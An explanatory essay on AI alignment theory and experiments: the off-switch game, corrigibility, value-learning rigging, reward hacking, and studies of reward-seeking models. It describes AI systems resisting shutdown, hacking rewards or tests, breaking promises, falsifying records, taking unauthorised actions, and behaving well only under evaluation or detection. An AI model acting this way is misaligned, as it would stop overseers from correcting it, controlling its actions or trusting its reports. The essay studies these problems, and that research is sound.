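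Gabriel thinks that people who didn't know their own place in society would probably also want opportunities for human control over AI. This is a promising candidate for the minimum because people with very different values could want it. But a rule that people must always be able to stop a system is about what they could do, whether or not they ever do it. Skalse and Abate call such goals modal. They prove that a designer who knows the environment can always write a reward equivalent to a modal goal, but that no single reward works in every environment unless the goal doesn't really depend on what is possible there. A designer who relied on a fixed reward to keep a system under human control would therefore have to know in advance every way the system could escape that control.

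## Can an AI system be kept correctable while it learns what people want?

Most of the negative results so far, including the theorems about over-optimisation, assume that designers fix the reward in advance and the system then optimises it whatever happens. People rarely follow instructions that way. An employee whose instructions would produce an absurd result will usually stop and ask. Some researchers have tried to get similar behaviour from AI systems by designing them to treat the stated reward as evidence about what people want, rather than as the goal itself.

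### Treating the stated reward as evidence

Inverse reward design, a method that Dylan Hadfield-Menell developed with colleagues, assumes that designers write rewards that work well in the situations they have in mind. If a designer wrote the proxy $\hat r$, the system can work out which true rewards $r$ would have made that a sensible choice:

$$P(\hat r \mid r) \propto e^{\beta J_r(\pi_{\hat r})}$$

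Here $\pi_{\hat r}$ is the policy that the proxy produces in the designer's environment, $J_r$ is its true return there, and $\beta$ measures how carefully she chose the proxy. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each candidate true reward.

Suppose a designer wrote the reward (1, 1, 0) for the cleaning robot while testing it in a house with no kitchen. The zero carries no information about kitchens, because any other number would have led to the same behaviour in that house. In a house with a kitchen, a robot that took the reward literally might clear the attic by piling its contents on the kitchen floor. A robot using inverse reward design would be unsure how bad that was, so it could keep out of the kitchen or ask.

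This helps with situations the designer didn't foresee, but not with rewards that were wrong from the start. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* points out that the method assumes the stated reward leads to nearly the best performance. That assumption failed in CoastRunners, where the score led to bad behaviour in the same game its designers were using.

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning goes further by doing without a stated reward. It is a game between a person and a robot who share one reward function that only the person knows. In an interview with Filan (2021), Hadfield-Menell contrasted this with ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, in which a robot watches someone and infers her reward. If the robot sees her wash her face and fetch coffee, then naively optimises the reward it infers, it will wash its own face and try to drink coffee. In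 the cooperative game, it learns to have her coffee ready. She also knows that the robot is learning from her, so she can choose actions that teach it, as people do when they give instructions or examples.

Hadfield-Menell described these games mainly as a tool for analysis. He thought that building current systems to play them would do little by itself to reduce the risk of catastrophe, because existing methods could not track uncertainty about goals well enough.

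### The off-switch game

The best-known result from this approach concerns whether a robot would let someone switch it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot considering an action whose value to a person is uncertain. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while she decides whether to press its off switch. The robot tries to maximise value for her, and being off has a value of 0.

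Suppose the action is worth either +10 or −10, and the robot thinks both equally likely. Acting at once is worth 0 on average, the same as switching itself off. If the person knows the value and decides correctly, waiting for the decision is worth 10 half the time and 0 the other half, or 5 on average. The robot therefore does better by leaving its off switch working.

Waiting is valuable because her decision gives the robot information before it commits. If she pressed the switch at random, waiting could never beat the better of the other two options. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if she always decides correctly, the robot never loses by waiting, and gains whenever it thinks the action could be either good or bad.

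The gain from waiting shrinks as the robot becomes more certain or the person less reliable. If the robot's best guess about the action is right with probability $c$, and the person judges correctly with probability $h$ whether the action is good or bad, the gain in this example is $10(h - c)$.

| Robot's confidence in its best guess | Person always right | Person right 90% of the time | Person right 70% of the time |
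|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| 70% | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 90% | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| 99% | 0.1 | −0.9 | −2.9 |

The robot gains by waiting only if the human is more likely to be right than it is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept this, and in some cases it is clearly right. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't give the child an off switch.

Their own model of human error is more optimistic than a fixed error rate. It uses the Boltzmann rule, so the human's mistakes become rarer as the stakes rise. If she is right about 88 percent of the time when the action is worth +10 or −10, she is right only 55 percent of the time when it is worth +1 or −1. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) calls this assumption unrealistic, along with the assumption that the robot's beliefs follow a normal distribution. People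 tend to take more care over important decisions, but a capable system's most important plans may also be the hardest to understand, in which case people would be least reliable when the stakes are highest.

Designers can't solve this by making the robot less confident than its evidence warrants. Suppose the evidence makes an action 99 percent likely to be good, but the designers have set the robot's confidence at 50 percent, and the person is right 90 percent of the time. The robot will always wait for the person's decision, which scores 8.9 on average, while acting at once would score 9.8. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this loss grows when the robot has more actions to choose from.

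### When the robot's beliefs are wrong

These results assume that the robot's uncertainty is accurate. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, showed how an ordinary programming mistake can remove the incentive to obey. In his example, a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. A person who knows the risky action's value tells the robot what to do. But in 10 percent of cases, a sign error in the robot's reward function turns the −50 into +54.

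A robot with this error thinks the risky action is worth either 2 or 54, and both are better than 1, so no order can change its choice. In 5 percent of cases the robot is faulty and the action is really worth −50, which lowers the average by 2.5. Since nothing in the game is worth more than 2, the robot does more harm than good on average whatever orders the person gives. An off switch doesn't help if the robot decides for itself whether to obey, because 2 and 54 are also better than 0.

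The same thing happens in the simpler game if the robot's prior gives −10 zero probability, since it will then treat any press of the switch as a mistake. A wrong model of the person can also cause this. If she is right 99 percent of the time but the robot believes she is right only 70 percent of the time, a robot that is 90 percent confident will act without her, although waiting for her decision would have been worth more.

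Carey also considered programming the robot to shut down whenever someone tells it to. The person can order the safe action and shut the robot down if it starts on the risky one. This strategy earns 0.9 on average, but it works only until the robot finds a way around the switch. A large reward for shutting down removes the incentive to avoid shutdown, but then even a working robot shuts down and does nothing useful. Another fix is to give the robot, on shutdown, the reward it would have expected to earn by continuing. This works if avoiding the switch slightly reduces the robot's reward, but fails if avoiding it brings a small benefit, such as spare parts that the robot can use for something else.

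The theorems about deference hold only if the robot's prior and reward function are free of such errors, so they don't cover the cases where people most need the switch. Carey argues for systems that obey a shutdown command under weaker assumptions, such as that one small, carefully checked part of the program works. His examples show that this part would also have to stop the robot from avoiding the command.

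### A system that can learn without deferring

In the off-switch game, the robot learns about the person's values only from whether she presses the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this an important limitation, since a robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself. Suppose the robot thinks an action is equally likely to be worth +10 or −10, and the person judges correctly 90 percent of the time. Letting her decide has an expected value of 4. Disabling the switch and studying her until the robot could judge correctly 95 percent of the time would raise the expected value to 4.5.

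Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* objects more generally that uncertainty about its goal gives a system a reason to defer only while people know something about that goal that it doesn't. The system would usually do even better by avoiding shutdown, learning everything it can from people and then pursuing the goal itself than by deferring. A system that foresees this has a reason to resist shutdown from the beginning.

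If the system ends up with people's real values, this may do no harm. The objection matters when the rule for learning values is wrong. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. People know which colour they like and the AI doesn't, so it has a reason to consult them. Once it learns that they like red, it no longer needs their advice and makes red paperclips.

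Making the system believe that it can't learn any more doesn't help keep it correctable. The system has a reason to defer only if it thinks that people's behaviour depends on the true values, and in that case it can learn the values by watching people. If it thinks that no observation could show which values are the true ones, it will maximise the average over the remaining possibilities, as if its goal were fixed.

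Astral Codex Ten also reports an exchange between Yudkowsky and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the off-switch paper. Russell objected that a method for learning values is real progress even if someone still has to get the method right. He compared this to how people can write an algorithm for square roots and prove it correct, even though nobody can guess the square root of a trillion-digit number. Yudkowsky agreed that a good learning rule is almost certainly much simpler than human values. But he thought that nobody knew such a rule, and that a system with a wrong one would resist shutdown as firmly as a system with a wrong goal.

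They also disagreed about whether anyone could build such a system. Yudkowsky had said that we don't know how to give a modern AI a goal like this. Russell replied that this is true only of systems based on deep learning, and that future systems might combine deep learning with methods that people can program more directly. He also maintained that the AI would let people switch it off, because it would start with weak beliefs about their values and become more certain only gradually.

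Russell's last reply seems right before the system has converged, provided that people remain its best source of information. It doesn't cover a system that has converged on the wrong values because its prior left out the right ones. So uncertainty about values can protect people while a system is still learning what they want, but not if there is a mistake in how it learns. Even then, the system might not resist correction. Arbital notes that this could happen if its goals concern only a limited task, or if its values are so close to people's that it would lose more than it gained by fighting.

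### Influence over the answers

A system that learns from people can affect what they tell it. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, examined this problem in systems that update their values as new information arrives. If such a system expects to score better under some values than others, it may gain by steering the evidence towards those values.

A robot might not know whether its owner wants it to cook or wash the floor, and think both equally likely. It is better at cooking, so it scores 1 for cooking when she wants that, 0.5 for washing when she wants that, and 0 for the wrong job. If it asks a neutral question and does what she says, it scores 0.75 on average. But if a leading question always gets the answer "cooking", a robot that takes her answer at face value expects to score 1 by asking it, so it asks the leading question. Its true average is 0.5, because half the time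 she wanted the floor washed.

Armstrong and his colleagues later called a learning process riggable if the system's choice of policy can change which reward function it expects, on average, to end up with. Accurate inference about a fixed preference is not riggable. For example, a robot that knew everyone answers "cooking" to the leading question would learn nothing from the answer. It would expect a reward of only 0.5 if it asked that question, so it would ask the neutral one instead.

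This requires an accurate model of how the robot's own behaviour affects people's answers. The Bradley-Terry formula in RLHF includes no such model, so it treats every comparison as if the system had not influenced it. Language models can then learn to defend wrong answers, as they did in Wen and colleagues' experiments, although those models were only responding to a reward, not planning to change one.

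Even with an accurate model, the problem remains if the robot can change what its owner wants. If it talks her into loving home cooking, she is sincere when she says she wants it. Armstrong and colleagues therefore propose the stricter condition that what the system learns should depend only on facts it can't influence. Feedback from people will rarely meet this condition completely, because talking to people can change their minds.

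### Updating the proxy as the world changes

People can also stay involved by replacing the proxy whenever it starts to do harm. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell studied this in their model of a machine that trades some things people value for others. At regular intervals, the person looks at the state of the world and either gives the machine a new proxy or switches it off.

Periodic checks aren't enough if the machine can be wasteful. Before the next check, it might destroy a huge amount of something the proxy leaves out for a tiny gain in something the proxy includes. The best outcome the person can guarantee is then no gain, which they get by switching the machine off immediately.

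Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient machine, which reduces an attribute only as far as its gains elsewhere require. They define the sensitivity of attribute $i$ as

$$\frac{\partial U/\partial s_i}{\partial C/\partial s_i},$$

where $U$ is utility, $C$ is the use of resources and $s_i$ is the level of the attribute. This is the extra utility from spending one more unit of resources on it. If the proxy contains the attributes with the highest sensitivities, and values them as the person does, then any small efficient change that raises the proxy also raises utility. The reason is simple: the machine can only move resources from less valuable uses to more valuable ones.

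In their recommender example, suppose a bad proxy has left revenue and quality at 7 each, and diversity and well-being at 1 each. The squares of the four levels still add up to 100, and utility is 16. The sensitivity of an attribute at level $s$ is $1/(2s)$, so it is 0.5 for diversity and well-being but only 0.07 for the other two. The designers switch to a proxy that adds up diversity and well-being, and the machine shifts resources evenly.

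| Stage | Revenue and quality, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| New proxy begins | 7 | 1 | 16 |
| Partway | 6.4 | 3 | 18.8 |
| All sensitivities equal | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| Same proxy continues | 1 | 7 | 16 |

The new proxy is no more complete than the old one and would do just as much damage if the designers left it in place. It helps because they stop in time. They would gain nothing if the machine went from the first row to the last between two checks. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that utility keeps improving if the machine can't leave the region where the current proxy is reliable before the next check. The guarantee ends when the proxy has no room for another attribute as sensitive as those it already contains.

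Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell get a stronger result for a machine that also leaves unmentioned attributes unchanged. The person gives it a proxy with only the most and least sensitive attributes, and repeats this after each change. In the example, the first proxy could cover revenue and well-being, which would move from 7 and 1 to 5 and 5. The second would do the same for quality and diversity. Assuming diminishing returns, this procedure converges on the best possible state. But they acknowledge that it is hard to build a machine that avoids affecting a large and unknown set of things.

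The person needs to know much less than she would to write a complete reward. She has to know which things matter most at the margin now, but not how she would weigh well-being against revenue in every possible world. She still has to consider everything she values, including what the current proxy omits. If nobody measures well-being, nobody will notice that its sensitivity has risen. She must also be able to change the proxy when she wants to, so this approach still requires solving the shutdown problem.

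### Repairing a reward with comparisons

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the person works out each new proxy herself. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* proposes a way to do this automatically. The method starts with a hand-written proxy and learns a correction:

$$\hat r_{t+1}(s,a,s') = \hat r_{\text{proxy}}(s,a,s') + g_t(s,a,s')$$

In each round $t$, the method trains a policy on the current reward and collects examples of that policy's behaviour. People compare these with examples from a reference policy, such as one that imitates human drivers. The method then fits the correction $g_t$ to all the comparisons so far.

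When a comparison contradicts the proxy, the proxy may have underrated the better behaviour or overrated the worse one. The method favours the second explanation, because in most known cases of reward hacking the reward was too high. For the racing boat, it would lower the reward for circling before it raised the reward for finishing. The method also tries to preserve the original proxy where it agrees with people. Both preferences weaken over successive rounds, in case they are wrong.

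The researchers tested this method on four simulated tasks, including the traffic, insulin and pandemic simulators that Pan and colleagues used. In each task, averaged over three training runs, the method matched or beat every alternative, including learning a reward from scratch, and its final policies were better than the reference policies. This is good evidence that repairing a flawed reward can take far fewer comparisons than learning a new one. In the insulin task, however, performance eventually fell when the researchers optimised the repaired reward for longer than they had during the repairs.

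The guarantee for the version the researchers tested is modest. If a round of repairs leaves the best policy for the reward unchanged, that policy is at least as good as the reference policy. The repaired reward is then unhackable, by Skalse and colleagues' definition, over the set of just those two policies. The proof assumes that people make no mistakes and judge each example by how far it falls short of the best possible behaviour, which the researchers acknowledge is a strong assumption. A second theorem limits the total regret during learning, but only for a variant with extra exploration that they did not test.

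The comparisons in the experiments came from the true reward with some random noise added, not from people. The results show how much correction can achieve when the judge makes random mistakes but can't be fooled.

### How far correction can replace specification

Marklund and colleagues give three reasons why learning preferences during use should make a safe reward easier to specify. People can respond to what they see the system do, the system can ask about outcomes it is unsure of, and it may also learn what people want from the world around it. Marklund and colleagues leave open when continual updating would prevent a catastrophe.

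Feedback on what a system has done comes too late if the damage is permanent. Suppose an action is equally likely to be worth +10 or −10 a day for 100 days. If the system first asks an informed person and acts only if the action is good, it gains 500 on average. If it tries the action for a day before asking, it gains 495 on average if the harm stops when the action does, but 0 if the harm continues for all 100 days.

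Asking first avoids this, but it only works if people understand the proposal and the system recognises that it is unsure. Learning from the world takes less of people's time, but it gives the system less reason to keep listening to them, which is what worries Yudkowsky.

Repeated correction is therefore a convincing substitute for full specification when people can see the effects of a system's actions, undo them and intervene before they grow. People can do this with much ordinary software, and they could do it with ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins. Correction is a much less convincing substitute when a system acts faster than people can check, or makes mistakes they can't recognise or reverse. Designers of such a system would no longer have to write down everything people value, but they would have to make sure that it never gained by avoiding correction or by shaping the judgements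 it learns from. That specification is shorter and perhaps easier, but it has to be right before the system can exploit a mistake in it.

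## Does it help that language models already understand human values?

Researchers devised off switches and cooperative games for machines that start with almost no knowledge of what people want, but language models start with a good deal. If you ask a current chatbot whether a robot should clear the attic by piling its contents on the kitchen floor, it will answer no and give sensible reasons, even though nobody wrote it a rule for that case. If models already understand human values this well, the difficulty of writing those values down may matter less than it once seemed.

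### Barnett's argument

Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, took GPT-4 as evidence that specifying values is easier than Yudkowsky and his colleagues Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger had made it sound. In one of Yudkowsky's essays, someone wishes for her mother to be farther from the centre of a burning building, and a genie throws the mother out of it. Soares used an example from the film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse orders an enchanted broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room, because its goal leaves out everything else Mickey cares about.

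Barnett agrees that these writers always expected advanced AI to understand people. But a system that understands what people value might still lie or stay silent, so people couldn't rely on it as a judge. He uses "value specification" to mean an explicit function that people can consult and that rates any outcome about as well as an ordinary person would. He claims that GPT-4 came close to supplying this function, because it gave reasonable answers to ethical questions and usually followed the intended meaning of an instruction. He expected its successors to be able to judge pictures and other media soon, as well as text. He doesn't claim that GPT-4 solved the separate problem of making a system act on the function.

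If Barnett is right, the argument from complexity is much weaker. A developer with a good language model can replace the 1,000 bytes of Arbital's illustration with one line of code that prompts the model to judge how good a described outcome is. The values are as complex as before, but the model has already learned a description of them in pretraining. Barnett concludes that complexity only rules out writing the function by hand, and is little evidence of how hard it is to align systems that learn.

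A year later he restated the point without the history. Writers on AI safety around 2015 often imagined a system that would pursue a slightly wrong goal to its literal extreme. Language models mostly do what the user meant instead. He also quoted Bensinger, who acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to use language as well as GPT-3 or GPT-4 so early.

### Knowing what is good and acting on it

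Yudkowsky and Bensinger replied that Barnett had missed a step in their argument. They worried about getting values into the system's preferences, which determine what it does. The complexity of human values matters there because a complicated target is harder to hit than a simple one. They had never thought it hard for a very capable system to predict what people would approve of. Bensinger added that a one-line program could also phone a stranger and ask what is good, and that nobody would call that progress on alignment.

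The comparison is a little unfair, since developers can consult a language model a billion times during training but couldn't phone a stranger that often. But it does show that access to good judgements isn't enough, because somebody still has to build a system that acts on them.

Pretraining may help with that too. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, grants that a system can know what honesty is without being motivated by it. However, current models acquire concepts such as honesty and helpfulness before developers train them to pursue anything. Later training can then strengthen a tendency to act on a concept the model already has, which should be easier than creating both together. Neither side of the 2023 debate had much evidence on how often training does this.

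Soares made a different objection, that a function that rates ordinary outcomes correctly may still fail when a powerful system searches for the outcome the function rates highest. Suppose a language model judges plans as well as a careful person, except for one plan in 100,000, which is harmful but which the model scores above any good plan. A developer who checks the model on 1,000 plans has a 99 percent chance of finding nothing wrong. But the more plans a system considers before picking the one with the top score, the more likely it is to pick a harmful one.

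| Plans considered | Chance that the chosen plan is harmful |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 63% |
| 1,000,000 | Over 99.99% |

Barnett anticipated this reply and thought it set an unreasonable standard, since Yudkowsky's own essay locates the relevant judgements in an ordinary person's brain. That is a fair reading of the essay, but it doesn't make the judge safe, because an ordinary person would fail the same test. The evaluator who wrongly thought the simulated hand had grasped the ball had normal values. A language model with human-level judgement can therefore be a good adviser, and a good judge of ten plans, but still be dangerous when a strong optimiser is maximising its ratings.

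Barnett's argument therefore answers the worry illustrated by the stories of the broom and the genie. Whether it also helps with more capable systems depends on whether they search for whatever their judge rates highest.

### Turner's objection to reward maximisers

The researcher Alex Turner has long argued that reinforcement learning doesn't normally produce systems that search in this way. His 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* pointed out that reward is a tool for changing a model, and that the model need not adopt it as a goal. In the simplest version of the training method behind most language models, the update after each attempt is

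$$\Delta\theta = \eta\,R\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $\eta$ is the step size and $R$ is the reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$. The reward only sets how strongly the update makes that action more likely. The model may never receive $R$ as an input, and the update is the same whatever led to the action. If a model fixes a bug because it has a habit of fixing bugs, or because it expects a grader to check, the same reward strengthens whichever process was at work.

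In *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*, Turner denies that recent cheating by coding models refutes his claim that reward is not the optimization target. He says the term "reward hacking" covers two kinds of behaviour. One is finding an unintended solution to the task, as when a model writes the expected answers into its code to pass the tests. The other is optimising for reward itself, which would mean looking for whatever input made the model's reward signal as large as possible. Turner thinks nearly all known cases are of the first kind. He cites an Anthropic experiment that led a model through a series of easier exploits to see whether it would go on to modify its own reward function, which it did in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

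Turner admits that motives are hard to test, since different ones can produce the same behaviour. Even when a model writes about getting a higher reward, the text could mean several things. He has also withdrawn his 2022 argument that a system would form its main goals early in training, before it had a concept of reward, much as people come to care about their friends long before they hear about the brain's reward system. Language models encounter text about reward, graders and reinforcement learning during pretraining, before they receive any reward. They therefore learn what a grader is as well as what honesty means, and later training could strengthen either concept. Turner now considers reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022, though he still predicts that it won't arise spontaneously.

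Turner's objection affects some theorems more than others. Skalse and colleagues compare policies, and their result would hold even for a policy with no goals. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result about neglected attributes and Marklund and colleagues' bound on information both depend on something continuing to push the proxy upwards. Training can do some of this by trial and error, but only on behaviour that occurs in training. A finished model that doesn't aim at reward won't keep inventing new ways to raise it. If Turner is right, the harm from an imperfect reward should come mostly from exploits that training has already reinforced and any habits that grow out of them.

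A model is reward-seeking if it reasons about what would earn a high reward and acts accordingly. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, gives four cases to distinguish this from reward hacking, which means exploiting a reward.

| | Hacks the reward | Does what the designers intended |
|---|---|---|
| Seeks reward | Writes the expected test results into its code after concluding that this will score higher | Considers doing so, expects graders to catch it, and solves the task properly |
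| Doesn't seek reward | The boat that circles for points, with no concept of reward | Solves the task without thinking about the score |

A reward-seeking model is hardest to detect when it solves the task properly, because its behaviour looks perfect as long as it expects a competent grader.

### An experiment on what models think the grader wants

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to separate these motives in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI. They changed what a model believed its grader rewarded, then checked whether its behaviour changed to match. To instil the new belief, they trained the model further on invented articles and textbook passages that treated it as established fact. They chose this over the simpler method of putting the claim in a prompt because a capable model might disbelieve the prompt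 or recognise a test.

One new belief wouldn't be enough. If documents describe a grader that prefers one style of code and the model adopts that style, it may have inferred that users like the style too, or the documents may just have brought it to mind. The researchers therefore trained two copies of each model. For one copy, the grader $G$ preferred a feature $f$ and another authority $D$, such as users or the company's leadership, preferred the opposite. For the other copy they swapped the preferences. Their measure is

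$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f).$$

If the copies used the feature in 80 and 30 percent of their programs, the gap would be 50 points. A model that followed the other authority would have a negative gap.

They applied this to several stages of a capabilities-focused training run for OpenAI's o3 model that included no safety training. Across 14 evaluations on neutral matters of coding style, the models on average sided with the grader more as training went on. When the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, such as users and company leadership, the gap changed comparatively little.

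Another test concerned honesty. The model could finish a task only by using a tool it had explicitly promised its supervisor not to use. The documents described either a grader that rewarded finishing the task and leaders who wanted honesty, or the reverse.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
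| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late model went against its developers' stated wishes in both conditions, breaking promises when they wanted honesty and mostly keeping them when they wanted the task done. The 87 percent was close to its rate before it read any of the documents, so it had apparently been acting all along as if graders rewarded finishing the task.

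*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the work, reports a similar pattern in a test where the model was under pressure to falsify regulatory reports. The researchers also checked the method on models whose dispositions they knew. The open model gpt-oss-120b's average gap on one coding feature rose from 33 to 86 points after another group trained it to exploit its rewards. When the researchers trained copies to flatter users, graders or OpenAI's leaders, the largest gap on short programming tasks always favoured the authority that the copy was trained to flatter.

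These results support Yudkowsky's distinction, because the documents left little doubt about what the developers wanted and the late model acted on something else. They are weaker evidence against Turner, because following beliefs about a grader in a coding task is much less than searching for the input that maximises a reward signal. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking whether it pursues approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. The results still undermine one reassuring inference from Turner's view, that a model which isn't a pure reward maximiser will ignore changes in what it thinks earns reward.

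OpenAI's customers never used these versions of o3, and the results don't show how much reward-seeking remains after safety training. Reinforcement learning also doesn't always have this effect. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, the pseudonymous researcher vigji (2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after its training on automatically checked tasks, and didn't find the effect. One replication on a different model, done during a training course, doesn't show which feature of OpenAI's run mattered. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) proposes a mathematical framework for studying such questions by measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common.

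Training a model on exploits may also affect its behaviour on other tasks. Højmark and colleagues cite work, including a 2025 Anthropic study by MacDiarmid and colleagues, which found that models trained on overt reward hacking misbehaved more on unrelated prompts. One explanation is that the model learns to treat the grader's approval as separate from doing the task. Changing the training prompt to ask for the behaviour the reward will favour can partly remedy this. The model is then less likely to learn that success means defying instructions, though it can still generalise in unwanted ways.

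### How often current models cheat

One recent experiment gives some support to Barnett's view. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) gave seven models programming tasks in which a test contradicted the written specification, much as *ImpossibleBench* had done. Two of them, both Claude models, followed the specification without further guidance. The other five cheated in 88 percent of the episodes that the researchers later repeated with an added sentence stating which instruction took priority. With that sentence, no model cheated in any of 280 episodes, and in 279 of them the agent left the test failing and reported the conflict.

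One sentence of English, which the models understood and obeyed, was enough to stop most of this cheating without a better reward function. In the original condition, the models that cheated had often redefined the rules, for instance by treating the tests as the real authority or the prohibition as applying only to normal cases. A person who wants to finish a task might likewise read an ambiguous instruction in whatever way is convenient. However, somebody still had to foresee the conflict and write the sentence.

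Telling a model what the designers want doesn't always fully correct its behavior. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) converted into text nine small grid worlds that researchers had built to test the safety of reinforcement learning. Each specification task has a visible reward and a hidden score for what the designers wanted. The prompts described the grid and the possible moves, but not the goal. In one task, a boat race, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini stepped back and forth between two squares to collect the same reward repeatedly, and got a hidden score of 12.7. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps and scored 48.4. Telling a related Qwen model to complete laps raised its hidden score from −9.1 to 22.0, still well below 48.4.

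GPT-5-mini's loop resembles the circling boat in CoastRunners, but it suggests poor play more than a successful hack. The boat outscored human players, whereas GPT-5-mini earned a visible reward of only 9.4, compared with 24.1 for the model that completed laps, and its hidden score was also poor. A different task gives clearer evidence of hacking. All four models took a short cut through a forbidden area whether or not a supervisor was present, and GPT-5-mini collected a visible reward of 28.1 against a hidden score of 13.4. But the models had no description of what the designers wanted, so the result is only weak evidence about models that understand the designers' wishes and disregard them.

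Çağatan and Zhao also trained smaller Qwen models directly on the visible reward. The gap between visible and hidden scores widened, and using larger models, up to 14 billion parameters, or changing the prompts didn't prevent this. They attribute the widening gap to the models' initial competence, because a model that can already score fairly well repeats the same approach and never reaches the safer policy. Prior knowledge from pretraining was therefore a handicap in this case.

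### What a low rate of cheating can show

A low measured rate of cheating is useful for comparing models on the same tasks and for estimating an upper limit on how often they cheat under the same conditions. If the 280 episodes without cheating were independent, they would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.1 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. An agent with that rate would cheat about 11,000 times in a million tasks. The 8 cases in 33,000 that Turner cites correspond to about 240 in a million, and whether that is few enough depends on what the agent can damage.

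Good behaviour in a test also does not reveal its cause. In another of Çağatan and Zhao's grid worlds, the hidden score measures whether the agent lets itself be interrupted. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored highest, at 41.3, because it mistook the interruption square for an object to collect and walked into it. More capable models can make the opposite kind of mistake. Højmark and colleagues observed models that recognised their experiment as a test and picked the answer they thought the evaluators wanted.

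Conditions in use may also differ from those in the test. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) describes a model that honestly reported a disappointing patient-satisfaction figure when its instructions demanded that it reach a target. When the researchers only gave it an incentive to do well, it falsified the records. The explicit demand apparently made the conflict obvious enough for the model to refuse, so a test with only such demands would have missed the problem. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), OpenAI reported that a model built for long tasks failed during internal use in ways that its pre-deployment evaluations hadn't captured. The company paused access and built new evaluations before restoring it.

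People also disagree about how much evidence of real cheating exists. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, graded 19 studies on how well they measured eight properties, including reward hacking. They rated the evidence for reward hacking "weakly plausible", with low base rates and no confirmation that it emerges in natural conditions. Their review covers systems only up to mid-2025. By contrast, the forum post *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* (2026) announces a collection of more than three thousand cases from ordinary use, some of which cost thousands of dollars. This collection is good evidence that cheating occurs outside laboratories, but we can't calculate a rate from it without knowing how many tasks the models attempted.

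### Why training can favour breaking rules

Models often know the rule they break. In *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, Baum (2026) offers an explanation that doesn't require the model to misunderstand anything. Baum starts with an incident in which an AI model carried out an unauthorised cyberattack despite safety instructions it appeared to understand, then considers an agent that gains reward for accomplishing a mission and loses some when an imperfect monitor detects a safety violation.

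Training can favour breaking the rules even when the monitor penalises only real violations. Suppose success is worth 10. An agent that follows the rules succeeds half the time, so its average reward is 5. If it ignores them, it succeeds 90 percent of the time, but the monitor catches 20 percent of violations and subtracts 15 for each one it catches. Its average reward is then $9 - 3 = 6$.

Raising the penalty to 25 reverses the result, because breaking the rules then earns only 4. But if the monitor's detection rate later falls to 10 percent, breaking the rules earns 6.5 and is again the better strategy. Baum warns that training can cause this drop, since anything that makes violations harder to detect also raises the reward. More training would then make the system less safe. In this example the penalty has to exceed 4 divided by the detection rate. If the monitor catches 1 percent of violations,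 the penalty must be above 400, and a single false alarm would cancel the reward from 40 successful missions.

An agent trained under these incentives learns to treat a rule as an obstacle that carries a penalty. Someone who wanted to do as intended would treat the same rule as evidence of what the developers cared about, and would apply it to cases the rule doesn't mention. Inverse reward design treats a stated reward this way, but nothing in the agent's training rewards it for reading rules like this.

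Developers also train models to behave well, but this may not solve the problem, because a model can learn to behave differently in situations it can tell apart. Suppose alignment training consists of recognisable ethical questions, where respecting the rules earns a reward of 2 and breaking them earns 0, while missions are rewarded as in the original example.

| Policy | Missions | Alignment training | Total |
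|---|---|---|---|
| Always respects the rules | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Always breaks them | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Respects them only in alignment training | 6 | 2 | 8 |

The conditional policy gets the most reward, and neither kind of training penalizes it. A model that followed it would discuss safety rules thoughtfully when asked and ignore them in the middle of a task. The model wouldn't need a plan to deceive anyone, because each kind of training would have taught it a separate habit.

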